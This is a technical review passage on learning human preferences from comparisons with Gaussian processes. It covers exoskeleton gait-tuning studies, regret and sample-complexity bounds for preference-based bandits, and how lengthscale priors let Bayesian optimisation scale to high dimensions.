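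People gave two kinds of feedback. They compared a handover with an earlier one, or they scored it from 1 to 10. The method uses the probit formula for comparisons and treats a score as the true reward plus normal noise. In the GP fit, each score adds the term

(score − f(x))² / (2σ_r²)

to the function S that the algorithm minimises, where σ_r is the noise in the scores. The new term is convex, so S stays convex. Scores also supply the scale and the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

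The robot chose its questions by drawing settings from its current policy, a probability distribution over the seven parameters for each hand speed, rather than by using an acquisition rule. It asked for feedback on the result, then used the GP to predict the rewards of many untried settings and shifted the policy toward the better ones. A limit on how far the policy could move in one update kept it close to settings that people had judged.

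In preliminary experiments, Kupcsik and colleagues found that the robot learned to hand over the bottle naturally and adapted to how the person was moving. This shows that the approach can work with eight inputs, but it is weaker evidence about learning from comparisons alone because they mixed scores with comparisons.

Later work on the same task relied more on demonstrations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people and used preference learning to improve the result. In their user studies, handovers that adjusted to a moving receiver were faster and more comfortable than ones planned for a stationary receiver. People can easily demonstrate handovers because they do them every day.

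### Finding a comfortable gait

People can't demonstrate how an exoskeleton should walk for them, which makes comparisons more attractive. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm called CoSpar and tested it on Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks without crutches. Wearers can judge the comfort of the gait but don't control it. The researchers also measured the wearers' energy use, but couldn't infer preferences from it because the robot did the walking and the wearers didn't need to make an effort.

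Three able-bodied people each tuned one parameter, step length, with 15 options from 8 to 18 cm. CoSpar chose each gait by Thompson sampling. After every trial, the person said whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one, and could suggest a longer or shorter step. CoSpar treated each suggestion as another comparison, in which the suggested gait beat the one just tried.

Each person completed 20 trials, which allowed at most 19 comparisons between consecutive gaits and up to 20 suggestions. After five trials, CoSpar had narrowed the preferred step length to a fairly small range. Tucker and colleagues had fixed the lengthscale at 3 cm beforehand, nearly a third of the full range, so each answer informed the rewards of many neighbouring step lengths. The suggestions probably helped too, since adding them improved the results of all three versions of CoSpar tested in simulations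 with 100 random two-parameter rewards.

At the end, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest predicted reward, then ranked them without knowing the predictions. All three people's rankings matched the model's. The chance of guessing all three rankings correctly is 1 in 216, so CoSpar had learned something about each person. But the gaits were chosen to be far apart in predicted reward, so the test can't show whether the top one was better than its close neighbours.

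Only one of the three people went on to tune two parameters at once, first step length with step duration (150 combinations) and then step length with step width (90 combinations), again with 20 trials each. The blind rankings were consistent with the model both times. A successor, LineCoSpar, extended the approach to six gait parameters.

### Mapping what people like

CoSpar learns most about gaits near the best one, whereas *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) is designed to learn the reward over all the gaits that a person finds acceptable. Li, Tucker and colleagues wanted to understand why people prefer some gaits to others, so they needed to know about mediocre gaits as well as good ones. They tested three non-disabled people in Atalante and varied four parameters: step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways and forward.

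Exploring four parameters so widely is difficult because comparisons provide little information and many of the gaits may be unpleasant. *ROIAL* addresses both problems by asking for a label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" as well as a comparison with the previous gait. A label with five categories carries up to 2.3 bits, more than twice as much as a comparison. Comparisons are still useful for ranking gaits with the same label. The researchers expected the labels to be noisier, because a person must remember every earlier gait to label them consistently.

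The labels also show which gaits to avoid. *ROIAL* assumes that a gait belongs to the worst category if its reward is below a threshold b. It only tries a gait x if

μ(x) + λ s(x) > b

where μ is the predicted reward and s its standard deviation. A positive λ lets the algorithm try uncertain gaits, and a negative one makes it cautious. With λ = −0.45 in simulation, it visited fewer bad gaits than with no restriction. It predicted comparisons among acceptable gaits about as well, and labels slightly better. Avoiding unpleasant gaits therefore cost little, although some visits to them remained. That is tolerable when a bad gait is uncomfortable but unacceptable if it could injure someone.

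The full grid of gaits was too large to update after every answer, so the algorithm used only a random subset each time. In simulations with three parameters, a subset of five gaits worked nearly as well as the full grid.

The experiments with three people produced a reward map for each of them. The maps showed some preferences that all three shared and others on which they differed, and Li and colleagues could identify which parameters most influenced each person's feedback. A linear reward would also have shown which parameters matter, but only with the reward rising or falling steadily as each parameter changes. With only three people, the maps are better evidence that the method works than that people in general share any particular preference.

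### Six settings in twenty comparisons

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of an exoskeleton with only 20 comparisons. The 3.8 kg device helps the wearer's hips move, but the wearer does most of the work. The parameters set the timing and strength of the motors' torque, or turning force, at three points in each stride, and a smooth curve connects the points.

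The GP uses the probit formula, the Laplace approximation and the anchored kernel of Bıyık and colleagues. To choose a question, the algorithm scores each option separately as

μ(x) + √β s(x)

which favours options that have a high predicted reward or are still uncertain. It uses a larger β for one option than for the other and reduces both as answers accumulate. Scoring options separately is fast, but unlike information gain it takes no account of whether the person can tell the two apart. If they can't, the algorithm records one vote for each option, which leaves the estimated difference unchanged while making the model more certain that the two are similar.

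The algorithm also searches mostly near settings that have done well so far, drawing 90% of its candidates from a normal distribution centred on those settings and the rest from the whole range. This helps it find a good setting with only 20 comparisons, but it may miss a better one elsewhere.

Five able-bodied people, four men and one woman, tuned the device at three walking speeds. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes, including a few test comparisons between the final torque curve and a random one. Participants chose the final curve 90.7% of the time, and they chose the random one more often when the two were similar. Random curves are a weak baseline in six dimensions, even though the researchers limited them to a sensible range. The test shows that the algorithm found good settings, but not how close they were to the best.

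The study also measured energy use, but in only two or three wearers. At the three treadmill speeds, assistance reduced it by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. Part of that reduction only offsets the extra effort of wearing the device. Compared with walking without an exoskeleton, the reduction was 8.6% to 13.0% on the treadmill and 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor route.

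These savings include the benefits of both assistance in general and tuning. A separate test with two people better isolates the effect of tuning. Peak muscle activity was 19.0% higher with random torque curves than with tuned ones at one speed, and 22.8% higher at another. This suggests that the preferences reflected a physical effect, although muscle activity and comfort aren't the same thing.

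Numerical data could reduce the number of comparisons further. Theiner and colleagues tuned the planner of an autonomous car by combining people's comparisons with a formula that roughly scores driving in simulation. In one version, the person's reward is

f(x) = ρ g(x) + δ(x)

where g is a GP fitted to the simulated scores, δ is a second GP that corrects it, and ρ sets how far to trust the scores. This resembles the learned correction to a hand-written reward that Cao and colleagues used with a neural network. In the driving example, combining the two sources significantly reduced the number of experiments that needed a person.

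### Few comparisons with neural networks

Bıyık and colleagues compared the GP only with a linear reward, and the exoskeleton studies tested no other reward model on the same people's answers. It would be misleading to set their 20 trials or comparisons against the hundreds or thousands used to train neural rewards, because the GPs had one to six inputs and only had to find or map good settings, while the neural rewards had to train whole policies.

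Other exoskeleton studies allow a closer comparison. Liu and colleagues list an ankle exoskeleton study that trained a neural network on preference data collected beforehand from several people. That study took 50 iterations to tune four parameters, while Liu and colleagues tuned six in 20 comparisons. They also list a GP that tuned two parameters of a soft back exosuit in 12 iterations. These results favour GPs, but the devices and stopping criteria differed, so it's unclear which model needs fewer answers.

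The ankle study also points to an advantage of training a network on earlier users, which counting one person's answers doesn't measure. The network starts with some idea of what people tend to like, while the GPs in these exoskeleton studies started from scratch with each person. That helps if a new user resembles the earlier ones, but it requires collecting data from them first, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical in rehabilitation.

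A direct test would be easy to run on mini-golf. Researchers could give a small neural network the same two inputs and the same 15 answers as the GP, then compare the two models' predictions and best shots. They could also use an ensemble of networks to choose questions, which would show whether any advantage of the GP comes from its predictions or from its better estimate of uncertainty.

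## How many comparisons each kind of model needs in theory

Statisticians work out how quickly a model's error falls as the number of comparisons n grows. Their results cover every reward in a large class, whereas the robot experiments compare the models on a handful of tasks. The rate depends mainly on whether the true reward has the form the model assumes and on the number of features d.

### Correct and incorrect parametric models

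If the reward really is a weighted sum of d features, the typical error in its predicted reward differences is roughly proportional to √(d/n). *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a precise version for weights fitted by maximum likelihood. With probability 1 − δ, the squared errors over the pairs already compared add up to at most about

κ [ log(1/δ) + d log(n/d) ]

leaving out some constants. The factor κ comes from the response model and is explained below. Dividing by n gives an average squared error of about κd/n, apart from the logarithm. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, whether there are two features or ten. Doubling the number of features only doubles the comparisons needed for the same error.

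None of this holds if the parametric model has the wrong form. Suppose a person likes 65 km/h best and dislikes faster and slower speeds equally, and the algorithm shows them pairs of speeds spread evenly between 30 and 80 km/h. The best linear reward always favours the faster speed, so it is wrong whenever the two speeds average more than 65 km/h, which happens in 18% of pairs. More answers make the algorithm more certain of the slope but don't reduce this error, which is called misspecification bias.

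### Why extra features slow down a flexible model

A non-parametric model avoids this bias for a wide class of rewards, but it must learn the reward region by region. Suppose an algorithm divides feature space into cells of width h and fits a simple reward in each one. If the true reward is smooth, the fit inside a cell is off by about h^α, where a larger α means a smoother reward. With α = 2, for example, the reward's slope changes gradually, and a straight-line fit is off by about h².

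Narrower cells reduce this error but leave fewer answers per cell. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, there are about h^(−d) cells, so each gets about nh^d of the n comparisons, and the noise in those answers adds an error of about 1/√(nh^d). The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal. Solving for h gives n^(−1/(2α+d)), and so

error ≈ n^(−α/(2α+d))

This is the classical rate for estimating a smooth function from noisy data. A GP uses a kernel instead of cells, but the same limit applies.

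With α = 2, halving the error requires cells narrower by a factor of √2. That multiplies the number of cells by 2^(d/2), and each cell needs four times as many answers.

| Features | Increase in cells | Increase in comparisons | Increase for a correct parametric model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 32 times | 128 times | 4 times |
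| 20 | 1,024 times | 4,096 times | 4 times |

Smoother rewards are easier. With ten features and α = 5, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 128.

A wrong parametric model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce. If a linear reward model has a bias of 0.1 and the non-parametric error is exactly n^(−α/(2α+d)) with α = 2, the non-parametric model needs 1,000 comparisons to bring its error down to 0.1 with two features, 10,000 with four and 10 million with ten. The true numbers depend on constants that the rate leaves out, but the gap between two and ten features would still be very large.

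### When the number of inputs overstates the difficulty

The d in these rates can be the intrinsic dimension of the data, which may be smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose camera images have 10,000 pixels but differ only in the position of a robot arm with three joints. The images then lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 10,000-dimensional space, so their intrinsic dimension is three. Only cells that touch the surface need data, and their number grows as h^(−3).

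Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved a related result for deep networks trained on preferences. They assume that the reward depends on the inputs only through m smooth features, which nobody has to specify in advance. The average squared error of the learned reward is then at most about

ε² + ε^(−2m/α) / n

apart from constants and logarithms. Here ε is the error that the chosen size of network would have with unlimited data. A network of fixed size keeps the ε² term however many comparisons people answer, so it can suffer from misspecification bias just as a linear reward can. A larger network has a smaller ε but more weights to learn, which increases the other term.

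If the designer enlarges the network at the right pace as answers accumulate, the typical error falls as n^(−α/(2α+2m)). The number of pixels doesn't appear in the exponent. A network that grows like this is non-parametric in the sense used here, although it has a fixed number of weights at each size.

The rate in this guarantee has 2m where the classical rate has d, so with α = 2 and two hidden features, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of 8 times under the classical rate with d = 2. The designer would also need to know α and m to choose the network's size. The error is an average over the kinds of states and actions that people compared. For a policy that visits different ones, Li and colleagues multiply the bound by a factor that grows with the mismatch. They also let the person reject both options in favour of a fixed one with a reward of zero. This removes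 the undetermined constant, but ordinary comparisons don't include that choice.

A GP with a standard kernel can benefit when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, but it can't learn the m features by itself.

### Regret and maximum information gain

These rates describe reward learning. For reward optimisation, theorists usually bound the cumulative regret, which adds up how far both options in every question fall short of the best one. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, define it as

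R(T) = Σ_t [ P(x* preferred to x_t) + P(x* preferred to x'_t) − 1 ] / 2

where T is the number of questions, x_t and x'_t are the options in question t, and x* is the best option. If the person would prefer x* to each of the two options 70% of the time, the question adds 0.2. This measure suits an exoskeleton, because the wearer has to walk with every gait that the algorithm asks about. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per question shrinks toward zero, so the algorithm eventually asks mostly about options that are nearly the best.

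How fast R(T) grows depends on the kernel, through the maximum information gain:

Γ(T) = max ½ log det( I + K_T/λ )

Here K_T is the matrix of values of the pair kernel k_pref between T comparisons, λ acts as a noise variance, and the maximum is over all sets of T comparisons. Γ(T) is the most information that T noisy measurements of reward differences could give about the reward. It depends only on the kernel and the range of behaviours, whereas the expected information gain of a single question also depends on the person's answers.

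Two extreme cases show what Γ(T) measures. If each comparison involves behaviours unrelated to those in all the others, K_T is diagonal and Γ(T) grows in proportion to T, because no answer helps predict another. If the reward is linear in one feature and every pair differs by 1 in that feature, all the answers give information about the same single weight, and Γ(T) = ½ log(1 + T/λ). Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 then adds only about 0.35 to Γ(T).

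The common kernels fall between these cases. The Matérn kernels in the table allow rougher rewards than the squared-exponential kernel, and their parameter ν controls the smoothness. The growth rates leave out constants and, for the Matérn kernels, logarithmic factors.

| Kernel | Growth of Γ(T) |
|---|---|
| Linear | d log T |
| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |

For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ(T) grows as (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of features. As with the linear kernel, this is eventually slower than T, but with more features it takes more comparisons before Γ(T) stays below T. Even the best regret bound below is useful only after that point. If all constants are 1, it comes at about 93 comparisons with two features, 330,000 with four, and 5 × 10^17 with ten.

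### The factor κ

The other quantity in the bounds, κ, measures how flat the response model can get. It is the largest value, over all pairs of options, of 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve. For a reward difference z, this is

1/slope = e^z + 2 + e^(−z)

which is 4 when the options are equally good, about 10 when z = 2 and about 150 when z = 5. If rewards range from −5 to 5, z can reach 10 and κ exceeds 22,000.

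Where the curve is flat, the answers barely depend on the size of the reward difference. If the difference is 9, the person picks the worse option about once in 8,100 questions, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000. An algorithm would need many thousands of answers to tell these two differences apart. κ therefore increases the number of comparisons needed to learn the exact size of every reward difference, and the bound for linear rewards above includes κ.

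Finding the best option doesn't require knowing the exact size of a large reward difference. A few answers are enough to show that one option is far worse, and the algorithm can then stop including it in comparisons. A bound that grows with κ is also misleading, because it gets worse as people answer more consistently, even though consistent answers should make the best option easier to find. When β is fixed at 1, more consistent answers correspond to larger reward differences, and so to a larger κ.

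### Regret bounds for kernel rewards

*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) gave an early regret guarantee for comparisons with kernel rewards. It assumed that the average answer equals the reward difference. For yes-or-no answers, this would make the probability of choosing an option rise linearly with its advantage, which conflicts with both the probit and Bradley-Terry models. The following bounds all assume Bradley-Terry.

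The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last three columns give the exponent of T in each bound for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. An exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because regret can't grow faster than T.

| Source | Regret bound | 1 feature | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (Γ(T) T)^(3/4) | 0.88 | 0.96 | No guarantee |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ² Γ(T) √T | 0.67 | 0.79 | No guarantee |
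| Kayal and colleagues | √(Γ(T) T) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Γ(T) √T + κ Γ(T)³ | 0.67 | 0.86 | No guarantee |

The first row is the bound for POP-BO. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first bound on total cumulative regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation. POP-BO keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then compares its previous option with the one that could beat it by the most under any of those functions. This optimism makes it try uncertain options, and the set of plausible functions shrinks as answers arrive.

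In the same year, *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause) improved the dependence on T by choosing both options together. For each pair, the algorithm computes a cautious estimate of how often the first option would beat the second. The first option it picks is the one whose lowest estimate against any opponent is highest, and the second is the opponent that gives that lowest estimate. However, as Kayal and colleagues point out, the bound has a factor of κ², which is about 485 million when rewards range from −5 to 5.

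Kayal and colleagues removed κ from the main term with an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm collects comparisons for the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain according to the kernel, then discards every option that is very likely to lose to some other option. The next round uses only the remaining options. With 10,000 comparisons in total, the rounds have 100, 1,000, about 3,200 and about 5,600 comparisons, plus a short remainder.

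The questions within a round don't depend on the answers in that round, which allows narrower confidence intervals and saves a factor of √Γ(T). The rounds also remove clearly bad options, so the remaining comparisons are close. After the first round, the proof can therefore replace κ with 6, a value that corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.3. However, the algorithm can't react to answers until a round ends, and the bound applies only once T passes some threshold.

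*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the most recent bound, which covers general classes of reward functions, including linear and kernel rewards. Its algorithm, GINOP, scores each pair by adding the two predicted rewards to the uncertainty in their difference. It then selects the pair with the highest score for comparison, and it does not need rounds. The main term of the bound depends on the slope for a comparison of the best option with itself. This slope is always 1/4, so κ appears only in the second term.

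For linear rewards, the GINOP bound becomes d√T + κd³. Its main term matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve, and the second term doesn't grow with T apart from logarithmic factors. For kernel rewards, the result is less of an advance because its main term is larger than that of Kayal and colleagues by a factor of √Γ(T). The second term is smaller than the main one only if ν is more than 1.5 times the number of features, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume. With ν = 2.5, this holds for one feature but not for two, in which case the dominant term again depends on κ.

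Theorists have also studied neural dueling bandits, algorithms that use a very wide neural network to predict the person's preferences. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a regret bound by Verma and colleagues (2025) of κ d_eff √T. The effective dimension d_eff is roughly the number of independent ways the data can change the network's predictions. It plays the same role as Γ(T) for a kernel and can be far smaller than the number of weights, so a large network doesn't necessarily need many comparisons. However, this bound still has κ in its main term.

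### Comparisons against numerical scores

Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a near-optimal option takes about as many questions with comparisons as with numerical scores, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The scores in this theory are noisy, so, like comparisons, they don't show clearly which of two close options is better. This helps explain the result, which is surprising because a score seems to contain far more information than a choice between two options.

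The probit model makes it easy to calculate how much information is lost when a person says only which of two perceived rewards is larger, instead of reporting both, errors included. If the true rewards are nearly equal, the choice alone keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about their difference, so about 1.6 comparisons are worth one pair of scores. If the true difference is three times √2 σ, the choice keeps only 1.5%, because the person almost always gives the same answer. Comparisons are therefore an efficient way to separate good options from each other, but they reveal little about how bad the bad ones are. Real scores may also be noisier than the perceptions behind them, which would favour comparisons further.

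To find an option that loses to the best one at most a fraction ½ + ε of the time, the algorithm of Kayal and colleagues needs about

1/ε^(2+d/ν)

comparisons with a Matérn kernel. This matches the known lower limit for searches with numerical scores. If ν = 2, halving ε takes 8 times as many comparisons with two features and 128 times as many with ten, the same as in the table for reward learning.

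The limit comes from the hard case of a reward that is flat except for one small bump of height ε. The kernel's smoothness allows the bump to be as narrow as about ε^(1/ν), so it could be in any of about ε^(−d/ν) places. Checking each place takes about 1/ε² answers because the answers are noisy. Multiplying the number of places by the number of answers per place gives the formula.

Any comparison method can also run on scores by keeping only which of two scores is larger. It therefore needs at least half as many questions as the best method that uses scores. Kayal and colleagues present this argument as informal because the known limit for scores assumes normal noise, while Bradley-Terry corresponds to a different noise distribution. The conclusion is firmer for linear rewards, because the matching limit that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite applies directly to comparisons.

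### Why the bounds don't give a number for a particular robot

The kernel bounds assume that the designer knows the right kernel, including its lengthscale. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the lengthscale from the same comparisons. If the assumed lengthscale is too long, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and an algorithm that works in rounds may permanently discard the best option.

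The bounds also assume that the reward's norm is at most B. The norm is large for rewards that are large or change quickly relative to the lengthscale. The GP fit minimises S(f), whose second term is half the squared norm of the fitted reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a tight value of B may be unknown, and suggest doubling B whenever the answers look too unlikely. Over a continuous range of behaviours, a reward drawn from a squared-exponential or Matérn GP prior has an infinite norm under the same kernel, so these theorems don't cover typical rewards from the prior.

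The third assumption is that the response model is correct. If it assumes that people compare partial returns when they actually judge by regret, for example, this also causes misspecification bias, which a more flexible reward doesn't remove.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds are for the hardest reward in the class to learn, such as one that is flat except for a narrow peak. That would be a strange preference for a person to have. If comfort rises gradually toward a broad peak, each answer points toward better settings, which may explain how an algorithm could tune six exoskeleton parameters in 20 comparisons.

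The constants are also very loose. For example, a robot might have one setting with 30 possible values from 0 to 1, and a person's reward might be known to be linear in that setting, with a weight between −1 and 1. If the designer wants 95% confidence that the recommended value would lose to the best one at most 60% of the time, the formula of Kayal and colleagues with λ = 1 guarantees this after about a million comparisons. But a linear reward is always highest at one end of the range, so the robot could reach the same confidence by asking the person to compare the two ends about 65 times and choosing the one they prefer more often.

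The simulations in these papers also ask far more questions than most people would be willing to answer. Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP with 2,000 questions about 30 options, which form only 435 different pairs. GINOP had lower regret than POP-BO and Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, and about the same regret as Kayal and colleagues' algorithm. This supports the theory's account of κ, but the growth rates determine which algorithm is better only after far more than the 20 or even 200 questions a person might answer.

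## Gaussian processes in high-dimensional robot tasks

In a robot task, "dimension" can mean at least four different numbers, so the reputation of Gaussian processes for failing in high dimensions does not necessarily rule them out for robots with many joints.

| What the number counts | Example | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | Atalante exoskeleton | 12 |
| Values in a raw trajectory | 12 joint angles at 200 moments | 2,400 |
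| Reward features | Driver simulation | 4 |
| Tuned controller parameters | Atalante's gait settings | 6 |

Extra dimensions make a GP's task harder only if they are inputs to the kernel, and these inputs are usually features or tuned parameters. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, tuned six gait parameters for the Atalante exoskeleton: step length, duration, width and height, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways and forward. A precomputed library of gaits converts these six values into movements of all 12 joints, so the GP only has to learn how comfort depends on them. However, the search can only find gaits in the library.

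A simple robot can also pose a high-dimensional problem. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has three motors. If each motor's command is a weighted sum of 11 measurements of the robot's state, the controller has 33 weights to tune. The same kind of controller for Walker2D, a two-legged version with six motors and 17 measurements, has 102 weights.

### Why a short lengthscale fails with many inputs

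The squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance between two behaviours. If each of d inputs runs from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 per input, so the typical distance is √(d/6). Distances vary around this value by only about 0.24, however many inputs there are. That is enough variation for some pairs to be close and others far apart when there are two inputs, but with 100 inputs almost every pair is about 4 apart, so hardly any behaviour has a close neighbour.

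The table shows how this affects the correlation between two rewards at the typical distance, for a lengthscale fixed at 0.5 and for one that grows in proportion to √d.

| Inputs | Typical distance | Correlation with lengthscale 0.5 | Growing lengthscale | Correlation with growing lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
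| 102 | 4.12 | 2 × 10^−15 | 2.07 | 0.14 |

With 24 inputs and a lengthscale of 0.5, an answer about one behaviour gives the GP almost no information about a typical other behaviour. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured this effect using the maximum information gain, Γ(T). With 18 inputs, the GP needed about 3,000 points before it differed visibly from a model in which all points are unrelated. With 24 inputs, even 5,000 points weren't enough.

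Hvarfner and colleagues proved that expected improvement picks a new point close to the best one so far when the points already tried are nearly uncorrelated and the best of them is above average. It does this because the GP predicts an above-average reward only near that best point. The algorithm therefore searches locally, although it wasn't designed to. Many researchers had believed that a search in high-dimensional spaces wastes its trials at the edges, where the GP is most uncertain.

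Learning the lengthscale from the data may not help. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that the gradient of the marginal likelihood can vanish if fitting starts from a short lengthscale. The correlations between data points are then so close to zero that a slightly longer lengthscale barely changes them, so the fitting algorithm has no gradient to follow.

### Lengthscales that grow with the number of inputs

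Hvarfner and colleagues fix this with a prior that favours longer lengthscales when there are more inputs:

ln ℓ ~ N( √2 + ½ ln d, 3 )

The most probable lengthscale under this prior is about 0.205 √d, which is the growing lengthscale in the table. The prior is broad, so the data can still shorten the lengthscale of an input that matters a lot.

The prior assumes that most inputs have a small effect on their own. With 102 inputs and a lengthscale of 2.07, moving one input across its full range leaves a correlation of 0.89 between the old and new rewards. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the correlation would be 0.14. A reward that changes sharply with all 102 inputs would violate this assumption, but no method could learn such a reward from a realistic amount of data.

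Tests with measured scores support the prior. On four tasks with 12 to 32 parameters, including simulated robots that push objects, swim and hop, an ordinary GP with this prior matched or beat TuRBO, a leading method that searches only near the best point found so far. On a 6,392-parameter controller for a simulated humanoid, it beat every other method tested by a wide margin. It did less well on a car-design problem with 124 parameters, where the best method was one that assumes only a few inputs matter.

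In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the leading methods and ran them on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, mostly for 1,000 iterations and with 20 repetitions. Restricting the GP with the new prior to a region around the best point did not improve its results on these problems. They also argue that there is no convincing evidence that more complex models, such as Bayesian neural networks, outperform a well-implemented GP on problems of this kind. Rankings were much less stable on artificial test functions, where a different method won each time.

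These results bear on the choice between parametric and non-parametric rewards, because a squared-exponential GP comes to resemble a linear reward as its lengthscale grows. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) considers the limiting case, a GP with a linear kernel, and hypothesises that it can compete in high dimensions once modified to deal with problems in the geometry of the search. This model is parametric, so if the hypothesis is right, part of the GP's success with many inputs comes from giving up the flexibility that distinguishes it from a linear reward.

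### The missing test with comparisons

Neither Hvarfner and colleagues nor Doumont and colleagues tested the prior on comparisons. The argument about distances should still apply, because the kernel is the same whether people give scores or choose between options. A good prior may matter more with comparisons, since each one gives less information about the right lengthscale than a score does.

Long lengthscales make some comparisons uninformative. If the model assumes that each of 102 parameters has a small effect, it predicts that a person can barely tell apart two settings that differ in only one of them. The person would then have to compare settings that differ in many parameters at once, which is easy to arrange in simulation but could be unsafe on a real robot.

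Current software and experiments don't settle whether lengthscales should grow with the number of inputs. In BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation, the GP for comparisons has a default prior whose most probable lengthscale is 0.52 for any number of inputs. Menn and colleagues, who ran searches with up to 102 parameters, limited lengthscales to between 0.05 and 0.5. Under the prior that grows with the number of inputs, the most probable lengthscale would have been about 1.2 for Hopper and 2.1 for Walker2D.

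### From a grid to a line

The size of the grid of candidate behaviours is a separate obstacle. CoSpar, the earlier exoskeleton algorithm, computes the posterior for every gait on a grid. With m values for each of d parameters, the grid has m^d gaits. Ten values per parameter give 100 gaits for two parameters and a million for six. The covariance matrix for a million gaits has a trillion entries and takes up 8 terabytes. Tucker and colleagues found that with four parameters CoSpar was already inconveniently slow for a person waiting on it, and with five it was unusable.

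A GP doesn't need a grid, because fitting it involves only the behaviours that people have compared. CoSpar uses one because it picks the next gait by Thompson sampling, which draws the rewards of all the candidates together. LineCoSpar keeps Thompson sampling but considers far fewer candidates. Each trial has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest predicted reward. For the first trial, it uses a random gait instead.
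2. It places evenly spaced candidates along the line and adds every gait that the person has already tried or suggested.
3. It computes the posterior for these gaits only, with the Laplace approximation. The response model is logistic because this worked better than probit in the researchers' tests.
4. It picks one of these gaits by Thompson sampling, and the exoskeleton walks with it.
5. As with CoSpar, the person compares the gait with the previous one and can suggest a change to one parameter. If they have no preference, the algorithm records no comparison.

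With ten candidates per line, the thirtieth trial involves at most 10 + 2 × 29 = 68 gaits, and this limit would be the same with 60 parameters.

Using a line limits which gaits the person can try next, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate. A GP predicts the same reward for a gait regardless of which other untried gaits are in the calculation. The best gait may lie far from the line, but the next trial uses a new line.

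LineCoSpar does not address the large distances between settings in high dimensions, however. Its simulations used a lengthscale of 0.15 for every parameter. On a test function with six inputs from 0 to 1, two random settings are typically 1 apart, and the correlation between their rewards is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each comparison therefore gives information only about settings close to the ones compared. Every line passes through the best setting found so far, so some candidates are always close enough to benefit from earlier comparisons.

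### LineCoSpar in simulation and on six people

Tucker and colleagues first tested LineCoSpar on the Hartmann functions, two standard test problems with three and six inputs. With three inputs, it reached good settings sooner than CoSpar, averaged over 100 runs. CoSpar couldn't run with six inputs. LineCoSpar still worked there when the simulated people's choices were noisy enough that they picked an option worth 1 point more only 88% of the time. The six-input function's values range from 0 to about 3.3.

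They then simulated the exoskeleton study with 100 random reward functions of six gait parameters. LineCoSpar was trying high-reward gaits after about 20 trials with suggestions, but took longer without them. According to the formula printed in the paper, these functions are linear in the gait parameters. A linear reward model could have represented them exactly, so this simulation doesn't show that a GP was necessary.

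Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then completed 30 trials each, in about an hour of testing. This gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions per person. The researchers then had each person compare the predicted best gait with four random ones, without saying that the search was over. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once.

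The predicted gaits won 20 of their 24 comparisons with random gaits, and the chance of doing that well by guessing is below 1 in 1,000. LineCoSpar had clearly learned something about people's preferences, but random gaits are a weak baseline here too, since a gait better than 83% of the alternatives would win about as often if people answered without error.

The researchers also used these final comparisons to fit a parametric reward with four weights, derived from a model of walking as an inverted pendulum. They fitted one set of weights to five people at a time and used it to predict the sixth person's preferences. The predictions were 62.5% to 100% correct for five of the people but only 12.5% correct for the other, who had different tastes and preferred gaits in which the body stays balanced over the feet.

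### Searching near the current best

Choosing the next comparison is also harder with more parameters. For Walker2D, a pair of settings has 204 numbers to choose, or 102 if one option is the current best. The acquisition function may have many local peaks, and it is nearly flat far from the GP's data. In tests by Menn and colleagues, a full search with EUBO took 33 seconds with six inputs (about half a second per trial) and 4,921 seconds with 64 (about eight seconds per trial), though part of the increase comes from fitting more data.

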